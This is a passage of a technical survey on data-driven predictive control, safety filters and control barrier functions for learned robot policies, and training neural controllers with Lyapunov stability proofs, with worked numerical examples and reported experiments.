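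Coulson and colleagues also tested the algorithm outside the theorem's assumptions, on a simulated quadcopter with nonlinear dynamics and noisy measurements. The quadcopter had 12 state variables and four rotors. The recording had 214 steps of 0.1 seconds each, the minimum for a linear system of that size with the chosen window lengths. For comparison, they fitted a 12-state linear model to the same data and used it in a conventional predictive controller. In 30 repetitions with fresh data, DeePC consistently achieved a lower value of the objective function and violated the position limits for less time. They advise caution about this comparison. The two methods are identical without noise or nonlinearity, so DeePC's advantage must come from how each method handles these imperfections. Later theoretical comparisons found that either method can perform better, depending on factors such as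 the length of the recording.

### A fixed feedback law from the same data

Predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every step. De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, use the lemma to compute a fixed rule u = Kx once, from a recording of inputs and states. Collect the recorded states in a matrix X₀, the inputs applied in those states in U₀, and the states that followed in X₁. For any rule K there is a matrix of weights G such that

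X₀G = I, U₀G = K, and the closed loop is x(k+1) = X₁G x(k).

The formula no longer contains the unknown plant matrices. In the five-step example, weights of 1.125 on the first time step and −0.5 on the third combine the recorded states to 1.125 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 1, the inputs to −0.5, and the next states to 1.125 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.125 = 0. The rule u = −0.5y therefore takes this plant to zero in one step. An engineer can also use the formula to test a proposed controller before connecting it, by computing the eigenvalues of X₁G.

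To find a stabilising rule for a larger plant, De Persis and Tesi substitute X₁G into Lyapunov's condition. A change of variables turns the condition into a *linear matrix inequality*, a convex problem of the kind Tanaka used for neural networks in the 1990s. Every solution gives a stabilising rule, and every stabilising linear rule corresponds to a solution.

De Persis and Tesi test their method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs, which is unstable without control. Fifteen samples, or 1.5 seconds of data, were enough. The rule they computed to minimise a quadratic cost matched the one that standard software computes from the true equations to within about 10⁻⁷. Recording an unstable plant under random inputs is risky on a real machine, but they point out that the required length of the recording is known in advance, and that an engineer who already has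 a stabilising controller can leave it on and add the exciting signal to its output.

They also prove that the method tolerates a limited amount of measurement noise, though in the reactor simulations it tolerated much more than the proof covers. The theorem's condition held for noise of around 10⁻⁴, but the computed rules stabilised the plant consistently at 10⁻² and in more than half the cases at 10⁻¹. Checking the condition requires a bound on the noise and a bound on how strongly the unknown plant can amplify its state. A stricter version of the condition requires only the noise bound.

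### What noise does to the planner

A small measurement error can ruin the predictions in the five-step example. In the exact recording, the fourth column is 1.125 times the first. If the sensor reports the last output as 0.5725 instead of 0.5625, subtracting 1.125 times the first column from the fourth leaves zeros except for 0.01 in the bottom row. The planner can add any multiple of this difference to a plan. Adding 100 times the fourth column and −112.5 times the first changes the predicted next output by 1 without changing any input. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome will therefore choose plans that the plant cannot follow.

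Coulson and colleagues had already penalized large weights for the quadcopter, but without a stability proof. *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (Berberich, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such proof for a predictive controller that uses only recorded data. It starts with the noise-free case and adds a terminal constraint requiring both input and output to equal their target values for the last n steps of every plan. One step would not be enough, because the output can pass through its target while the hidden state is still moving. The paper then uses the patching argument from ordinary predictive control to prove that a plan always exists and that the state converges exponentially to the target.

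For noisy data they change the planning problem in two ways. With ε̄ as the bound on the noise, the planner minimises

(cost of the predicted trajectory) + λ_g ε̄‖g‖² + λ_σ‖σ‖²

subject to the terminal constraint, the input limits, agreement with the latest measurements, and

H(u)g = ū, H(y)g = ȳ + σ.

The *slack variable* σ allows the predicted outputs to differ slightly from what the recording implies. Without it, there might be no weights that fit the noisy measurements. The penalty on g, called *regularisation*, discourages solutions that exploit the noise. In the five-step example, the weights of 100 and −112.5 would add about 22,700 to ‖g‖². According to Berberich and Allgöwer, this penalty is the most important change. The method often works well without the slack variable, but omitting the penalty can cause problems even with noise-free data, because of rounding errors.

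The proof must also change the patching argument, because with noise the old plan would leave the plant near the target instead of exactly at it, and the new plan needs up to n extra steps to correct the difference. Berberich and colleagues allow for these steps by applying n inputs from each plan before computing the next.

Their theorem uses a function V, the optimal planning cost plus a term for the size of the last n inputs and outputs, both measured from the target. For any chosen level of V, if the noise is small enough and the other conditions below hold, the set of states under that level is invariant, and

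V(t+n) − β(ε̄) ≤ c(V(t) − β(ε̄)) for some c between 0 and 1.

V therefore approaches the level β(ε̄) exponentially. This level rises with the noise bound and is zero when the noise is zero, so the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the noise. The assumptions are as follows:

- The plant is linear, its inputs can steer the state anywhere, and its outputs eventually reveal the state.
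- Noise affects only the output measurements. It may have any distribution but must stay within a known, small bound.
- The engineer knows an upper bound on the number n of state variables.
- The horizon L is at least 2n, and the recorded inputs are persistently exciting of order L + 2n and strong compared with the noise.
- The weights λ_g and λ_σ lie within certain ranges.
- There are limits on the inputs but none on the outputs.

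An engineer can arrange some of these conditions, but what counts as "small" or "strong", and which ranges are permitted, depend on constants of the unknown plant. Berberich and colleagues therefore call the theorem qualitative. It implies that a longer recording or larger recorded inputs should enlarge the region of attraction and reduce the final error, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether the loop will be stable with a particular recording.

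### Four tanks in simulation

They tested the scheme on a simulated, linearised four-tank system with two inputs and two measured outputs. The system settles by itself, but predictive control with a short horizon and no terminal constraint is known to destabilise it. The recording had 400 steps, compared with the minimum of 113. Its inputs were random values between −1 and 1, and its measurement noise was at most 0.002. The targets for the two outputs were 0.65 and 0.77, and each plan covered 30 steps.

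With the terminal constraint, the outputs reached their targets with only slight deviations, but they diverged when the constraint was removed and the other settings were kept the same. A larger penalty on the inputs stabilised the loop even without the constraint.

| Setting | What happened when they varied it |
|---|---|
| Penalty on weights, λ_g ε̄ | Good control from 0.05 to 0.5; unstable if too low, larger final error if too high |
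| Penalty on slack, λ_σ | Possibly unstable below 500; no upper limit found |
| Horizon L | Good control from about 7 to 70 steps |
| Assumed number of state variables (true value 4) | 10 worked; fewer than 4 could make the loop unstable |

These ranges are wide enough to suggest that tuning is practical, at least for a small linear plant. But the main simulation computed a new plan at every step, and the theorem guarantees only local stability for that version. The theorem fully covers the version that applies four inputs from each plan, and that version tracked the targets slightly better.

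The method also takes more computation than planning with a model. With 400 recorded steps, the planner has to choose 367 weights, whereas a planner with a model would choose 60 input values. The number of weights grows with every extra recorded step, although long recordings suit the theorem better. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the computation. A recent one, *Fast-DeePC* (2026), reformulates the problem with soft constraints, which penalise violations instead of forbidding them.

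Later proofs, which Berberich and Allgöwer survey, remove several of the original restrictions. Some allow replanning at every step, and others replace the terminal constraint with a sufficiently long horizon or enforce output limits with a safety margin for prediction errors. A particularly useful change lets the planner choose the resting point and penalises its distance from the target. The engineer then does not need to know whether the plant can rest at the target, which is hard to determine without a model. This change also enlarges the region of attraction.

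### Nonlinear plants

The lemma fails for nonlinear plants, which include almost every real machine, because sums and multiples of their recorded behaviours need not be possible behaviours. For example, suppose a plant follows y(k+1) = 0.5y(k)² + u(k). From an output of 1 with no input, it moves to 0.5. Doubling this window predicts that an output of 2 leads to 1, but the plant stays at 2. More data can make the predictions worse. For a linear plant with one state variable, the four rows of the two-step matrices always depend on one another, and this dependence determines the prediction. Enough varied data from the nonlinear plant makes all four rows independent, so some choice of weights fits any next output. As with noise, the planner can then select whichever prediction best meets its objective.

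Engineers have applied the method to nonlinear machines anyway. Berberich and Allgöwer list successful applications, including a quadcopter, electric motor drives, a four-legged robot, grid-connected power converters, building control and battery charging. The list includes no performance figures, so it doesn't show how much the method improved on a conventional controller. For most nonlinear machines, a proof requires more than the original lemma.

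**Fresh data.** One option is to use the lemma only where the plant is nearly linear. Close to an output of 1, the term 0.5y² is approximately y − 0.5. The constant −0.5 means that behaviours can't simply be added, but if the weights add up to 1, the constant appears once in the combined window and the prediction is right again. The controller must keep replacing its recording with the latest measurements so that the data describe the plant near its current state.

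Berberich and Allgöwer describe a theorem for this scheme that applies to smooth plants in which the input enters linearly, and again guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the target. The planner must choose resting points close to the current state, so that the plant moves slowly and the recent data stay relevant. The scheme works from any state close to one in which the plant could rest. Berberich and Allgöwer compare this to a car that can reach its destination from any position if it does not drive too fast. Researchers have used the scheme on a real four-tank system and a soft robot.

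Like adaptive neural controllers, the scheme needs its latest data to be persistently exciting, but good control removes the variation this requires. Engineers can add a small disturbance to the input, stop updating the data once the plant has settled, or reward plans that keep the inputs varied. Berberich and Allgöwer regard a rigorous solution as an open problem. Guaranteeing that the outputs stay within limits is also an open problem in this setting, which is a serious gap wherever safety depends on those limits.

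**Known nonlinear terms.** Other researchers extend the lemma itself to particular classes of nonlinear plant. Suppose a plant follows y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + au(k) + bu(k)², and the engineer knows which terms appear but none of the three coefficients. The plant is linear if u and u² are treated as separate inputs, so the lemma holds exactly when the data are sufficiently varied. The planner must still keep the second input equal to the square of the first, which generally makes the planning problem non-convex and harder to solve reliably.

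**Koopman embeddings and kernels.** The *Koopman* approach looks for functions of the state that evolve linearly even though the state itself does not. Consider

x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k), x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k) + x₁(k)².

The square of x₁ is multiplied by 0.25 at every step, so x₁, x₂ and x₁² together follow a linear rule. But if an input u is added to the first equation, the square also includes a term in x₁u, and the rule is no longer linear. Most controlled plants have no exact finite embedding of this kind, so engineers have to approximate. *Kernel methods* replace hand-chosen functions with a measure of similarity between data points, but that measure also involves assumptions about the plant.

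Berberich and Allgöwer object to all these extended lemmas because it is hard to verify that the plant belongs to the class for which the guarantees hold. For some classes, the proofs allow for a limited approximation error, but the user has to supply a bound on that error. Trained networks with internal memory are also nonlinear systems, so the original lemma describes them only approximately and near one operating point.

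### The planner as a ReLU network

A more direct connection with neural networks runs the other way. O'Neill, Drummond and Baldivieso-Monasterios (2026), in *Feasibility certificates for DeePC*, show that DeePC for a linear plant is itself a ReLU network, with weights that they compute from the Hankel matrices instead of by training. Let z be the recent history of inputs and outputs together with the target, and let φ be the ReLU function. The planned inputs are

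u* = W_f φ(ζ) + Y_f z, where ζ solves ζ = Wφ(ζ) + Yz + b.

The network is *implicit* because ζ appears on both sides of its equation, so the computer has to solve for ζ instead of calculating one layer after another. Each unit corresponds to one limit on an input or output. A negative value shows how far the plan is from that limit, and a positive value shows how strongly the limit constrains the plan. While no unit is positive, the controller is a linear rule.

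O'Neill and colleagues use this structure to determine which histories allow the planner to keep finding a plan. They compute three nested sets of histories. From any history in the smallest set, the simple linear rule works for ever without any limit becoming active. From any history in the middle set, DeePC without a terminal constraint always finds another plan. The largest set contains every history from which some choice of inputs could respect the limits for ever, whether or not DeePC would choose those inputs.

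For the earlier plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with an input limit of 1, the linear rule −0.5x and a state that must stay within 10, the smallest set runs from −2 to 2 and the largest from −5 to 5, including both ends. The middle set lies between them, and its size depends on the horizon and the cost function.

These sets let an engineer check a piecewise linear controller using only a recording of the plant. They guarantee that a plan will exist, but that alone does not make the loop stable. The analysis leaves out the slack variables that noisy data require, and it applies only to linear plants.

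## Predictive control as a safety filter for learned policies, from 2011

O'Neill and colleagues computed the histories from which a planner can always find another plan. A safety filter can apply the same idea to a learned policy. Before each action, the filter checks whether there would still be a safe way to continue afterwards, and changes the action if not.

### From a threshold to a safe set

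The oldest safeguard is a switch to a conventional controller at a set threshold, like the monitors on NASA's F-15. This takes little extra work on small drones, because their designers usually have a conventional autopilot already. *Learning and Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Shukla, 2020) describes 15 test flights between November 2019 and March 2020 in which a network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the airspeed and altitude of a light foam aircraft. The flights covered 21 scenarios, one of them in extreme wind, and a conventional linear controller flew the same missions for comparison. The network coped with gusts and with errors in the aircraft model, but engineers can't work out where to set a switching threshold from successful flights alone.

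If a car approaching a wall can slow by at most 1 m/s², it needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. A rule that brakes within 5 m of the wall acts too late at 4 m/s, when the car needs 8 m, and far too early at 1 m/s, when it needs half a metre. The car is safe as long as its distance d from the wall is at least v²/2, so the rule must account for both distance and speed.

Gillula and Tomlin turned this idea into a general scheme in 2011, as Wabersich and Zeilinger recount in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). An engineer uses a model to compute a set of safe states and a safe controller that can keep the plant inside it. For the car, the safe states are those with d ≥ v²/2, and the safe controller applies full braking. A learning algorithm can apply any input inside the set, and the safe controller overrides it at the boundary. The engineer can then change the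 task or the policy without redoing the safety analysis.

Computing the set is the hard part. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the practical limit at three or four state variables, unless the designer accepts a conservative set, which excludes many safe states. A grid with 100 points per variable, for example, needs 10⁸ points for four variables and 10²⁴ for the 12 variables of a quadcopter.

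Aswani and colleagues took a different approach in 2013 with *learning-based MPC*, a form of predictive control in which the planner enforces the limits with a simple model whose error has a known bound, and uses a second, learned model only to predict how well a plan will perform. A poor learned model can therefore waste energy or time, but it can't cause the system to violate the limits. The same research group had already used the method to fly a quadrotor. Wabersich and Zeilinger object that schemes of this type are often conservative and take considerable expertise to design. These schemes also require the user to adopt the planner as the policy, so a network trained in some other way can't be used.

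### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger's *predictive safety filter* accepts any policy, as the 2011 scheme does, but replaces the precomputed safe set with a planner that runs at every step. The engineer supplies only a small *terminal safe set*, from which some simple controller keeps the plant within its limits for ever. The filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
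2. The filter searches for a backup plan, a sequence of N inputs that keeps the predicted states within all limits and ends in the terminal safe set. Among these plans it chooses the one whose first input is closest to the proposal.
3. The plant receives this first input. If a backup plan can begin with the proposal itself, the proposal passes unchanged.
4. If no N-step plan exists, the filter searches for a plan one step shorter than the last one. It keeps shortening the horizon until an N-step plan exists again.
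5. If the horizon shrinks to zero, the plant has reached the terminal safe set and the simple controller takes over.

With an exact model, step 4 always succeeds because the unused part of the last plan is still valid. Ordinary predictive control also appends a new step to the old plan, but the filter may be unable to do so, because the definition of the terminal safe set allows the plant to leave the set as long as it stays within its limits. If the set is invariant, the filter can always append a step and never needs a shorter horizon.

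Let the car be 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with a policy that asks to accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next second. The terminal safe set consists of standing still anywhere short of the wall. The most permissive backup plan applies some acceleration a for one second and then brakes fully. During that second the car covers 4 + a/2 metres and its speed changes to 4 + a, so it stops in time if

4 + a/2 + (4 + a)²/2 ≤ 10.

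This simplifies to a² + 9a + 4 ≤ 0, and the largest a that satisfies it is about −0.47. The filter therefore replaces the requested acceleration with braking at 0.47 m/s². If it had passed the request on, the car would have been 5.5 m from the wall, moving at 5 m/s, and would have needed 12.5 m to stop.

After the filtered second, the car is moving at 3.53 m/s and is 6.23 m from the wall, which is exactly its stopping distance. From then on, only full braking is safe, whatever the policy proposes. A filter that makes the smallest possible change at each step tends to use up the whole margin and then intervene hard. The filter can also fail if its horizon is too short. Stopping from 4 m/s takes at least four seconds, so a filter with a three-second horizon would find no backup plan, even though the car is still safe.

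The filter's objective doesn't include the task, so the filter keeps the car from hitting the wall but doesn't help it park. Wabersich and Zeilinger consider this an advantage because keeping a plant safe is generally an easier design problem than controlling it well.

### Allowing for model error

The plan above has no margin. If the brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of 1, the filtered car still hits the wall, at about 1.1 m/s. If the filter requires every plan to stop 1 m short of the wall, it brakes at 0.73 m/s² in the first second. If it then brakes fully, the car with the weaker brakes stops about 0.4 m from the wall.

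Wabersich and Zeilinger use margins that grow along the plan. At planned step i, every limit shrinks by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 + r + r² + … + rⁱ⁻¹), with r = √ρ.

Here ε sets the size of the allowance, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the plant back to a planned trajectory. After one time step, the state planned for step i + 1 becomes the state planned for step i, where the limits are slightly looser. The extra room is enough to absorb the effect of the latest model error, so a corrected version of the old plan still satisfies the limits.

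A learned model is usually accurate near its data and inaccurate elsewhere. The filter therefore assigns a set of possible errors to every state and input, and rejects plans that pass through regions where this set exceeds a size limit. As data accumulate, the sets shrink and the policy can explore further. For a linear plant, an engineer could also compute the predictions from recorded data, as in the data-driven controllers that Berberich and Allgöwer survey, although noisy recordings would need their own margins.

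Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε > 0 there is some error size ê > 0 with the following property. If the tolerated error is at most ê and a backup plan exists at the start, then with probability at least p the plant respects all its limits at all times. The theorem assumes that:

- The plant is deterministic, so nothing like a gust of wind acts on it. Its equations are known except for some parameters, for which the engineer has a probability distribution, and the filter can measure the state.
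- The limits on states and inputs are linear inequalities.
- The engineer knows a terminal safe set and a controller that keeps the plant within its limits from there. The functions that describe the set have a finite Lipschitz constant, so they cannot change arbitrarily fast.
- Near every planned trajectory, some feedback rule shrinks the distance to the plan by a fixed factor per step, using corrections in proportion to that distance. The rule only has to exist, because the filter never applies it.
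- With probability at least p, the assigned error sets contain the true model error at every step for all time. The sets also change gradually with the state and input.

The theorem shows that, for a chosen margin, some model error is tolerable, though it may be tiny. An engineer instead starts with a model whose error is given and has to find a margin for it. The proof contains a formula for ê, but the formula depends on constants of the feedback rule, which nobody has to construct. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest sampling instead. The engineer simulates the loop from many starting states with many parameter values, and lowers the tolerated error until no simulation breaks the tightened limits. A finite number of simulations can't prove that the resulting value is small enough for the theorem to apply.

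They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, half a metre long, that had to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees). The angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so the pendulum could overshoot upright by only 5 degrees, and the motor was too weak to lift it without swinging it first. The terminal safe set consisted of low-speed states within 30 degrees of hanging, with the motor off, so every full backup plan ended with the pendulum near the bottom. Each plan had 20 steps of 0.05 seconds.

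Sampling gave ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, which tighten the condition on a plan's final state by about 38 percent. After eight episodes, or roughly 30 seconds of data, the pendulum reached the upright position without violating any limits along the way, whereas the same policy broke them without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

This policy was easy to guard because it applied full torque in one direction and then the other, and only the switching time was learned. The test also departed from the theorem's assumptions. The learned model used polynomials where the true equation has a sine, so no choice of parameters could make it exact. The error sets extended one standard deviation in each direction, which is small for sets that must contain every future error with high probability. The simulation supports the filter's design, but the theorem's guarantee does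 not cover this particular loop.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* makes the check without planning. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, give the usual definition. Let the plant be dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and let h be a smooth function that is nonnegative exactly on the safe set. Then h is a control barrier function if, for some γ > 0, every safe state has an input that achieves

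dh/dt ≥ −γh(x).

Under this condition, h can fall quickly when it is large but cannot fall at the boundary, where h is zero. Any controller that satisfies the inequality at every safe state, and does not change arbitrarily sharply with the state, keeps the plant in the safe set for ever. The filter again applies the permitted input closest to the proposal. Since dh/dt depends linearly on u, finding this input is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Engineers have used such filters for cruise control and lane keeping, and researchers have recently applied the idea to text generation.

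For the car, h = d − v²/2 works. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a), so the condition becomes

a ≤ −1 + γh/v.

At 10 m and 4 m/s, h is 2. With γ = 1, the filter permits an acceleration of at most −0.5 m/s² at that instant, close to the predictive filter's −0.47, and computing this limit takes only one line of arithmetic. A smaller γ makes the filter brake earlier. With γ = 4, it would allow the requested acceleration of 1 m/s² at that instant but would brake harder later.

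This calculation looks ahead only through h, which contains the stopping distance. The more obvious choice, h = d, does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the brakes. Choosing h = d − v²/4 assumes brakes twice as strong as the real ones. At the boundary, the condition then requires a deceleration of 2 m/s², which the car cannot provide, so the quadratic programme has no solution. Dallas and colleagues call standard barrier filters myopic because they use only the current state and may intervene abruptly or too late. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine often takes an expert.

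Predictive filters need more computation, but they can work with a much cruder safe set. For the earlier plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with inputs between −1 and 1, an easy safe set is the interval from −2 to 2, where the rule −0.5x stays within the input limit. A guard that uses only this interval has to keep the state inside it. A predictive filter that uses the interval as its terminal safe set can operate up to about 3.8 from zero with five-step plans and about 4.5 with ten-step plans. The physical limit is 5, so further lengthening the plans extends this range by less and less.

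### Recovery after a violation

If an unexpected disturbance moves the plant to a state with no backup plan, a predictive filter's optimisation problem has no solution, and the filter returns no input when a sensible one matters most. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that even robust filters can fail this way, because each assumes a certain size or distribution of disturbance.

A common fix is to soften the limits on the states but keep the limits on the inputs strict. The filter first computes the smallest possible violations of the state limits. Then, among the plans whose violations are no larger, it picks the one whose input is closest to the proposed input. This always gives an answer, but it does not guarantee that the plant returns to safety, and the plant could keep violating a limit by the same small amount indefinitely.

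Wabersich and Zeilinger change the first computation in two ways. They tighten the state limits progressively along the plan, and they apply a control barrier function to the plan's final state, with a heavy penalty if that state lies outside the terminal safe set. The minimum total penalty is zero wherever a plan without violations exists, and positive elsewhere. They prove that this minimum decreases at every step while the state is outside the safe region, as a Lyapunov function does, so the plant converges to the safe region from any state in a larger region of attraction. The minimum penalty is itself a control barrier function, which the planner computes from one with a smaller safe set. A neural network can approximate it when the exact computation is too slow.

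The demonstrations are simulations of a small linear system and a vehicle. The method also assumes that the machine survives a constraint violation. It could bring a car back into its lane, but no choice of penalties can keep the car in the example from hitting the wall once it is closer than its stopping distance.

### Learned filters on cars and legged robots

For larger machines, researchers increasingly learn the filter itself. Dallas and colleagues start from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which assigns a value to every state. Their value is the smallest distance to the road's edge that the car will reach over the next few seconds if it is driven as well as possible. States with a nonnegative value are safe over that period. Because the value accounts for future motion, a filter can use it in a barrier condition without planning online. But the computation needed to find it exactly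 grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and their car model has eight. They therefore approximate it with a network trained to satisfy the equation that governs the value.

The difficulty is choosing the training states, because most states are either clearly safe or clearly beyond recovery. The informative ones lie on trajectories where the car touches the edge of the road and only just stays on it, moving parallel to the edge at the moment of contact. Dallas and colleagues find such contact points and compute backwards in time from them using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical set of conditions for optimal trajectories.

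With limited training, this cut the failure rate of a two-layer network from 66 to 30 percent in their evaluation. Longer training lowered the failure rate to 8 percent and narrowed the advantage over ordinary sampling. They compared the shape of the learned safe set with that of a network trained for longer, since nobody can compute the true set for this car. A proof of safety would require a machine check that the network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere.

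They then tested the filter in a real car on a closed course, where a human driver tried to race round an oval. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per step. It reduced the speed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the start of the turns, changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians, and kept the car within the track edges throughout the experiment. In one turn the driver steered too little, and the car left the track in a simulation that used the unfiltered commands. The test shows that a learned filter can act early enough on real hardware, but the filter was correcting a human driver, not a learned policy.

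Safety filtering is harder for legged robots because their dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) filters a four-legged robot's planned foot placements. A trained policy, which the method leaves unchanged, turns these targets into joint movements 50 times a second. About three times a second, the filter simulates the planned footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of alternative sequences and selects one that avoids obstacles and stays close to the original.

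The filter uses a learned estimate of future reward instead of a terminal safe set, because the states from which a walking robot can always recover are extremely hard to describe. The argument that a backup plan always remains therefore does not apply. In simulated clutter, the robot touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per run on average, fewer than with a barrier filter or a reachability filter based on a simplified robot model. Most of these contacts came from legs in mid-swing and from extra steps that the policy took without a command.

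More planning often increased contacts, because the robot had moved by the time a plan was ready. Doubling the optimiser's iterations from three to six raised planning time from 200–260 to 560–640 milliseconds, and contacts from around 30 to between 46 and 51. On the real robot, a plan took about 200 milliseconds with a horizon of six footsteps and 400 with eight. Shirwatkar and colleagues report that all hardware runs succeeded, but the filter relied on a map of the obstacles and ran on an external computer connected by cable.

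Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, avoid planning altogether, for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. One network estimates the worst future harm that would follow each action if the robot did its best from then on. A second network, the filter, learns to correct the policy's actions by minimising

(size of the change)² + λ × (predicted harm above a safety margin).

If no action is predicted to be safe, the same formula with a large λ selects the action with the least predicted harm. The filter therefore always returns an action and needs no separate recovery procedure.

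In simulation, the robot had to walk at a commanded speed without any part of its body entering zones that represented people. Over 4,096 runs, the predictive filter raised the share of runs without a violation from 80.37 to 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered reward. At one setting, a simple barrier filter, which treats the robot as a moving point with a safety radius, reached 99.71 percent with practically the same reward, a difference of only about ten runs.

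In a second task, each run began with a strong push. The learned filter reached 85.45 percent, compared with 84.52 percent for the best barrier filter and 21.53 percent with no filter. The robot often fell away from the protected zone instead of keeping its balance, which lowered its reward. Zhang and colleagues showed the physical robot recovering from a light push and falling away under a strong one, but they collected no safety statistics on it. They also state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

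### Interventions and unfamiliar states

A common objection to safety filters is that they make the learned policy perform worse. Each correction can push the machine into states that the network's training data didn't cover. The network may then propose poor actions, which leads to more corrections. A valid filter still keeps the machine safe, but the machine may never finish its task.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real robot arm. They used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. A barrier filter steered the gripper around the obstacle. For each combination of model, task and training data, they ran 20 trials:

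| | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter: task completed | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| No filter: completed without collision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter: completed without collision | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, after varied demonstrations | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, after demonstrations of avoiding obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

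Every unfiltered run in these tests had a collision, and none of the 240 filtered runs did. But with the original training data, the filtered π0.5 completed each task only once in 20 attempts, far less often than without the filter. The filter affected GR00T less, and slightly raised its completion rate on the sponge task.

The last two rows of the table show Huang and colleagues' remedy. They kept the number of demonstrations the same but had people perform the task along different paths, so that the demonstrations would cover more of the states that the filter's corrections might lead to. This worked even when the demonstrations included no obstacles, but the filter was still necessary. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in only 65 to 80 percent of runs with familiar obstacles and 35 to 50 percent with unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues also prove that extra demonstrations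 improve coverage if they resemble the filtered runs more closely than the original demonstrations do. A designer can't check that condition in advance, because the filtered runs depend on the policy, the filter and the surroundings.

The guarantee in these experiments also applied only to the ellipsoids that the filter used to represent the gripper and the obstacle. The filter located the obstacle with a camera and an image-recognition model, so the barrier condition does not protect the arm from an obstacle that the camera system misses.

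A more direct response in reinforcement learning is to leave the filter on during training. The policy then learns to control the filtered plant, including which proposed actions the filter will change and what happens next. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that, with a perfect filter, the best policy for the filtered plant earns as much reward as the best safe policy for the original plant. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would make a later violation unavoidable.

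Their experiments with a learned filter support the same conclusion. In a simulated driving task, a policy trained with the filter earned an average reward of 19.2 and had no violations. When the policy was trained without the filter's corrections, the reward fell to 9.0 and 1.6 percent of runs had violations, probably because the filter had learned from that policy's data.

A learned filter thus has its own distribution problem, and this one affects safety. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs partly on runs in which a cautious backup policy took control, so that the training data would include states near the limits. When they left these runs out in a simple braking task, the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 84 percent on average, with large differences between repetitions. Cutting the largest value of λ to a quarter of its original value reduced the share of safe runs to almost zero.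 A predictive filter with a valid model and terminal safe set does not depend on training in this way, but nobody has yet supplied both for a 29-joint robot.

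## Training a neural controller together with its stability proof, from 2017

The proof for a safety filter covers only the filter. Other researchers try to prove that the neural network itself stabilises the plant. They need a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that falls along every trajectory, but there is no general method for finding one for a nonlinear control loop. Since 2017 they have increasingly trained this function together with the controller. A separate procedure then checks the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a region, including states between the training samples.

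### Growing a certified region

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, trained a neural controller for a plant whose equations they knew only roughly, and enlarged the region of proven stability as data came in. Their Lyapunov function was not yet a neural network, but they already had to account for model errors and for states between the ones they checked, two problems that recur in later work.

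The first problem appears even in the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). Give it the controller

u = −0.5x + s(x), with s(x) = 20[ReLU(x − 2) − 2ReLU(x − 2.05) + ReLU(x − 2.1)].

The function s is a narrow spike that rises from 0 at x = 2 to 1 at x = 2.05 and returns to 0 by x = 2.1. An engineer who tests the states 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on will miss it. At each of these the next state is 0.7x, so the Lyapunov candidate V(x) = |x| falls by 30 percent. But near x = 2.03 the spike exactly offsets the fall, and a state that starts there stays there. Three neurons are enough to make such a spike, so testing a finite set of states can't rule one out without further assumptions.

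Berkenkamp and colleagues assume limits on how steep the plant, the controller and V can be. These limits give a constant L, the most that the one-step change in V can vary per unit of distance between states. If every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, V falls at every state provided it falls by more than Lτ at each grid point. Without the spike, L is 0.3 and a grid spacing of 0.1 makes τ = 0.05, so V must fall by more than 0.015. It falls by at least 0.03 at every grid point except zero, which proves that it falls at every state more than 0.05 from zero. With the spike, L is above 20, so V must fall by more than 1. It falls by only 0.6 at x = 2, so the test correctly fails.

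For the second problem they use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar for every state and input. The error bars are narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. A grid point now passes only if V falls by more than the margin for every outcome within the error bar. In the loop without the spike, this condition allows a prediction error of up to 0.585 at x = 2 but only 0.015 at x = 0.1.

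Learning then proceeds in a cycle:

1. Start with a controller that is known to stabilise some small region.
2. Train the network to reduce the long-term cost, with a penalty on the largest possible increase in V.
3. Find the largest set V(x) ≤ c in which every grid point passes the test.
4. Within this set, choose the state and input with the widest error bar, provided that the next state is certain to stay in the set. Drive the plant there and measure the result.
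5. Update the model and return to step 2.

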